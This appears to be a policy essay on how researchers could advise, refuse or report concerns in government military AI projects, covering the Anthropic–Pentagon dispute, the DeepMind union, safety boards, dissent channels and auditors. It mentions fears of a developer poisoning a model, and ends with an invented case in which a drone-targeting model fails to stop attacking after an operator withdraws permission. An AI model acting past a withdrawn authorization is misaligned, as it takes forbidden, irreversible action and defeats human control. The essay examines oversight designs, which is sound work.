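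AI also raises a problem that jet engines do not, because its maker keeps changing it. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael's memo also mentioned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Michael took as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood.

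In December 2025 Michael had asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* gives two versions of the answer. People familiar with the administration say Amodei told Michael to check with Anthropic during the attack, while people familiar with the company's view say it had offered to cover missile defence. If the first version is right, Michael had good reason to be angry, since no commander can wait for a supplier's permission while missiles are in the air.

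A single employee could do harm too. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Michael feared a rogue developer might "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. Scientists also often disagree. Edward Teller resisted the test ban that President Eisenhower wanted, while Hans Bethe helped study one. A rule that let weapons scientists overrule the president would have given Teller a veto as well as Bethe.

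### Advice, refusal and a veto

The Pentagon's argument is convincing against giving researchers a veto over lawful military policy, but much weaker against letting them give advice. When Kurchatov asked Khrushchev to call off the 1958 tests, he left the decision with Khrushchev. An elected leader who rejects a warning is still in charge, and voters can more fairly hold that leader responsible for a known risk than for one nobody reported.

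Professionals can also refuse to do something without preventing others from doing it. American soldiers must disobey plainly unlawful orders. The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions, but states still carry them out. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to notify their employer, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life. According to Zeale, a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists similarly argued in a court brief that Anthropic's refusal showed ethical responsibility.

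This comparison has two weaknesses. AI researchers have no professional code with comparable authority, so their consciences may differ greatly. Refusal can also become a veto if nearly everyone with a rare skill refuses at once. That limits elected leaders, but they accept the same limit whenever they rely on volunteers.

Secrecy is a problem for the Pentagon's own argument, which depends on Congress having set the rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects that officials and a company were instead working them out through "ad hoc haggling". Congress also cannot make rules for a project it doesn't know about. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and they knew very little about it. Harry Truman, then vice president, found out about it only after Roosevelt died. In a project that secret, researchers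 may be the only people who can tell legislators what they need to know.

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a reasonable compromise in which the Pentagon would keep final authority over lawful uses, and safeguards built into the model would provide a second check against mistakes. Researchers have a strong claim to report what they find to people with authority over the project, and a fairly strong one to withhold their own labour. They have little claim to block a lawful use that informed, elected leaders have chosen.

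### Would a government project be safer?

Two papers from 2025 describe very different ways to organize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control and asks how to make that project safer, without taking a position on whether this would be a good idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers private companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AGI companies, which a host government would regulate but promise not to seize.

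There are good arguments for government control. Without the government's help, companies may be unable to stop a hostile state from stealing their models, according to a RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. Competition also weakens companies' safety promises. Anthropic's policy at the time of the paper let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying about a domestic competitor. A government can also negotiate a joint slowdown with China, which no company can do.

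Against this, Bostrom argues that a national project would concentrate power. He compares ownership of such a project with worldwide ownership of company shares, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans owned the project equally and no one else had a share, it would score about 0.96, because Americans are only about 4.2% of the world's people. Ownership of company shares is slightly less unequal, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. He also doubts that Americans would keep democratic control of the project, since AGI could make a coup easier by automating much of the work of soldiers, police and intelligence analysts.

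Bostrom's numbers measure who would own AGI, not who could object to how it was built. Shareholders who wanted quick profits might be no more willing than a general to heed a warning. The main advantage of his model for researchers is that a company outside the government can still publish, sue and hire people who have left a rival.

### A council that can reach the leader

The simplest protection would be a scientific council whose members have security clearances, fixed terms and a legal right to meet the head of government without the project's managers present. Sakharov needed something like this when Slavsky refused to cancel the duplicate test in 1962. But access guarantees only a hearing, and Kurchatov still failed in 1958 even though he had it. A hostile leader could ignore the council, fill it with friends or abolish it, as Nixon abolished his group of science advisers.

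Hastings-Woodhouse wants a stronger body, a civilian board of technical experts that could stop the project. Congress would give it the power to approve or reject each training run at a new scale and each sensitive internal use of a finished model. The most dangerous steps would need more than a simple majority. The four physicists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945 on using the atomic bomb had no such power. They were not full members, and their advice was not binding.

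One model for choosing the AGI board's members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. The Department of Energy must answer the safety board's recommendations but can reject them. The AGI board would need binding powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors.

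A board like this partly answers the Pentagon's objection, because elected officials would create it and choose its members. It would judge only whether a model was safe to train or use, and leave strategy to the government. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategy are hard to separate, since fear of a rival can affect how much risk a board member accepts. Khrushchev could have used the same overlap to call almost any question political.

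Appointments would be the board's greatest weakness. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew these ideas tended to see the dangers differently from those who didn't. A president could therefore, without breaking any rule, appoint distinguished scientists who were unlikely ever to say no. A president could also leave seats empty or remove members who objected. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause.

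### Channels for disagreement

Most researchers would never meet the council, so they would need another way to raise a concern. Several federal agencies have channels for staff who disagree with a decision. Some only pass the objection upwards, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process must resolve it. Three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, review the case, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for an AGI project, open to contractors as well as officials. A surrogate could argue the case so the researcher stays anonymous.

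When Sakharov sent Khrushchev a note in 1961, Khrushchev scolded him publicly and didn't answer his arguments. A review panel would have had to address them, and a surrogate could have spared a more junior scientist the humiliation. A panel might have helped even more in 1962, when Sakharov's main point was that two bombs were nearly the same, because three independent designers could have checked that.

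Existing whistleblower law would only partly protect researchers who use such a channel. The federal Office of Special Counsel has called it "untested" whether the law covers people who use dissent channels. To be protected, contractors must also report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. One proposal would protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover more honest warnings, but also more mistaken ones.

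A leader who wanted to disable these protections could start by firing the people who enforce them. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general one night in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

### Telling legislators, or needing their consent

Cleared researchers should also be able to go straight to Congress. The current complaint process for intelligence staff excludes policy disagreements and can depend on an inspector general or agency head to forward the complaint. A better law would give researchers an option Sakharov lacked, letting them report a failed safety test directly to named members of the relevant committees, with cleared technical staff to help those members understand it.

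Legislators may still do nothing, particularly when the president's party controls both chambers, and they usually cannot tell the public what they learn. A hostile president could also limit knowledge of the project to a few congressional leaders, as Roosevelt's administration did.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive branch should need approval from Congress before using advanced AI in the government functions most open to abuse. This would be harder to evade than a reporting rule, which lets a project continue if nobody complains or nobody listens. The project would stop unless Congress agreed, so officials would have a reason to bring legislators the facts themselves. A president could still claim that a particular use fell outside the rule, and a vote might take too long in a war.

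### What the DeepMind union wants

The most developed attempt to win a right to refuse projects is at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026, employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted 98% in favor of asking Google to recognize it, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The figure covers only union members, so it doesn't show what other staff thought.

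The union's main demands concern what DeepMind's staff work on:

- an individual right to refuse a project on moral grounds
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- the return of Google's old pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms
- an end to the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI

A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork says the union also wants assurances about job losses from automation. That demand matters for the union's other demands, because a right to refuse is worth little to someone an AI agent can replace.

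Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The talks went badly, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. About 1,000 employees would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

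Even if the unions win a ballot, they may not get the right to refuse. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports DeepMind's argument that it would have to negotiate only over things like hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts and technologies staff work on. British law largely supports this, since recognition won through the committee normally covers only pay, hours and holidays. The unions would have to persuade Google to negotiate over anything more.

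A right to refuse individually would protect scientists like Boris Ioffe's colleagues, who had to work on a reactor for the hydrogen bomb in 1950. It would also spare people the losses Kapitsa suffered after he left the bomb project. But it would probably change policy no more than Landau's quiet withdrawal did, because managers can give the work to someone else. American safety law has a similar limit. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury, but that right did not allow the worker to shut the factory.

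A hostile government could defeat a right to refuse by hiring only people who promised not to use it. On a secret project, officials might treat a refusal as a sign of unreliability and withdraw the person's clearance. A union could make this harder by defending members and recording how often it happened. But a British union agreement would not bind a secret project in the United States.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher and early union supporter, won a smaller concession by resigning over military contracts that she thought lacked enough human oversight. She then revealed that her employment agreement barred her for life from making negative comments about DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company now plans to amend those clauses, including in existing contracts. As with Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI, publicity led to a change in the rules about speech, but DeepMind's military contracts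 stayed in place.

### Outside auditors

Auditors could check a researcher's claim without relying on the researcher or the project's managers. They would need clearances, access to the model, and the right to run their own tests. Khrushchev had no independent expert to tell him whether the second 1962 test was worth doing, because Slavsky, who wanted the test, ran both laboratories that could have advised him.

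For an AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, like the ones Congress created to monitor the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each new stage. It would have no role in deciding whether to continue, because people who want a project to go ahead tend to find its risks acceptable. But nobody has a well-tested way to calculate such odds.

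The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord could give companies some practice with audits before any takeover. But auditors depend on whoever controls their access. A hostile leader could choose a friendly firm, narrow the questions it may ask or classify its report. A rule that sends every report to Congress and the president at the same time would prevent the easiest kind of suppression, in which the president simply withholds the report from Congress.

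### One project or several?

Several competing projects would give researchers what Soviet bomb designers lacked, a rival employer to join. The projects could also check each other's results.

But a second laboratory can also make things worse. Chelyabinsk-70's wish to test its own bomb contributed to the duplicate test. Bostrom sees a similar problem with competing companies, because if one gives up a profitable but harmful product, another may sell it. Having several projects therefore makes it easier for researchers to leave but harder for any one group to stop something. Several projects help most when each has its own managers and customers and can decide differently on the same request.

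Bostrom does not say whether one company would be better than several. His single-company version would weaken researchers' leverage even without nationalization. The company could buy some of its competitors while the government held back the rest, for example by limiting their access to chips. A researcher who quit might then have nowhere comparable to work.

A hostile government can remove the other projects' advantage without closing them. It can impose the same terms on all of them, as Hegseth tried to do with the "any lawful use" clause. It might also use the Defense Production Act to direct so many chips to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, although lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice.

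### Terms agreed before a takeover

Researchers and companies have the most bargaining power before the government has their models. In 1945 Kapitsa asked that administrators' orders require a scientist's signature, but he was already inside the project and Stalin could do without him. AI companies could negotiate the conditions of any takeover in advance, such as a safety board whose decisions are binding, a right to refuse projects, and an expiry date for secrecy rules.

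Bostrom suggests ways to deter a government from breaking its promises. Foreign governments and pension funds would own shares in the company and so have a reason to defend it. Some of its data centres would be in other countries, which could seize them as a last resort if Washington broke its word. He also mentions a system in which several parties together could remotely disable the hardware. The Pentagon would probably see this as the kind of kill switch it accused Anthropic of having.

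These devices would mainly protect investors. A government could pay shareholders full value for a company and still put the company's researchers under secrecy rules, so researchers would need terms of their own. Those terms would be strongest in an act of Congress, since a president can cancel a voluntary agreement. But a later Congress could repeal the act, and courts might let the government suspend it during a war.

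DeepMind's history shows the risk of relying on private promises. When its founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much, partly because they doubted that Mark Zuckerberg shared their ethical concerns, according to Lovely. One founder, Demis Hassabis, told his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, meaning they would hold whatever Google's leaders later decided. Transformer reports that he settled for building trust and having a seat at the table. He still had that seat when Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 and signed the classified Pentagon deal a year later.

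### A failed test four days before deployment

In an invented case, a researcher with a security clearance tests a model on a Monday that chooses targets for military drones. The model is supposed to stop if the operator withdraws permission to attack. In 200 simulated withdrawals, it fails to stop six times, a failure rate of 3%. The military plans to start using the model that Friday and expects about 50 withdrawals a month. If the failure rate is the same in the field and each case is independent, the chance of at least one unauthorized attack in the first month is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

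| | Without the protections | With the protections |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The researcher tells a manager, who tells the official in charge | The researcher orders a temporary halt through a duty officer and reports in writing within the hour |
| Tuesday | The official accepts the risk and keeps the date | Auditors repeat the test and the safety board meets |
| Wednesday | The researcher complains to an inspector general, who has 14 days to respond | The board refuses approval; the president and cleared legislators get its reasons |
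| Friday | The model goes into use | The model waits, unless the president overrules the board in writing |

The official in the first column need not be reckless, since troops may be waiting for the system and the one it replaces may make more mistakes. Pentagon policy also favours speed. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, an article in the strongly partisan magazine The New American, quotes a directive saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the official may never tell the president about the six failures. The researcher could resign, but could not legally explain why in public.

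The halt in the second column comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who designed it for training runs and compares it to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull. Here the halt also covers deployment. The report could travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

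If anyone can order a halt, a saboteur can also use one to cause delay, which was part of Michael's worry about rogue developers. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the damage by requiring a senior person to approve any pause longer than an hour. If the researcher had set up the test wrongly, the auditors would probably find the mistake on Tuesday, and the model could still be ready by Friday.

If the failure is real, the delay could last much longer than a few days. Even if engineers change the model and it then passes all 200 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. They would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The president might reasonably decide that the troops cannot wait that long. The written override in this example, which is an addition to Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, leaves that choice with an elected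 leader who knows about the failures.

A hostile president could defeat most of the protections in the second column before Monday by filling the board with loyal members, choosing the auditors and restricting what legislators may know. The board would then approve the model on Tuesday, and the drones would fly on Friday. The researcher could still refuse to work on the model, and colleagues who knew about the test might refuse too. Whether their refusals delayed anything would depend on how many people refused and whether the project could finish without them.
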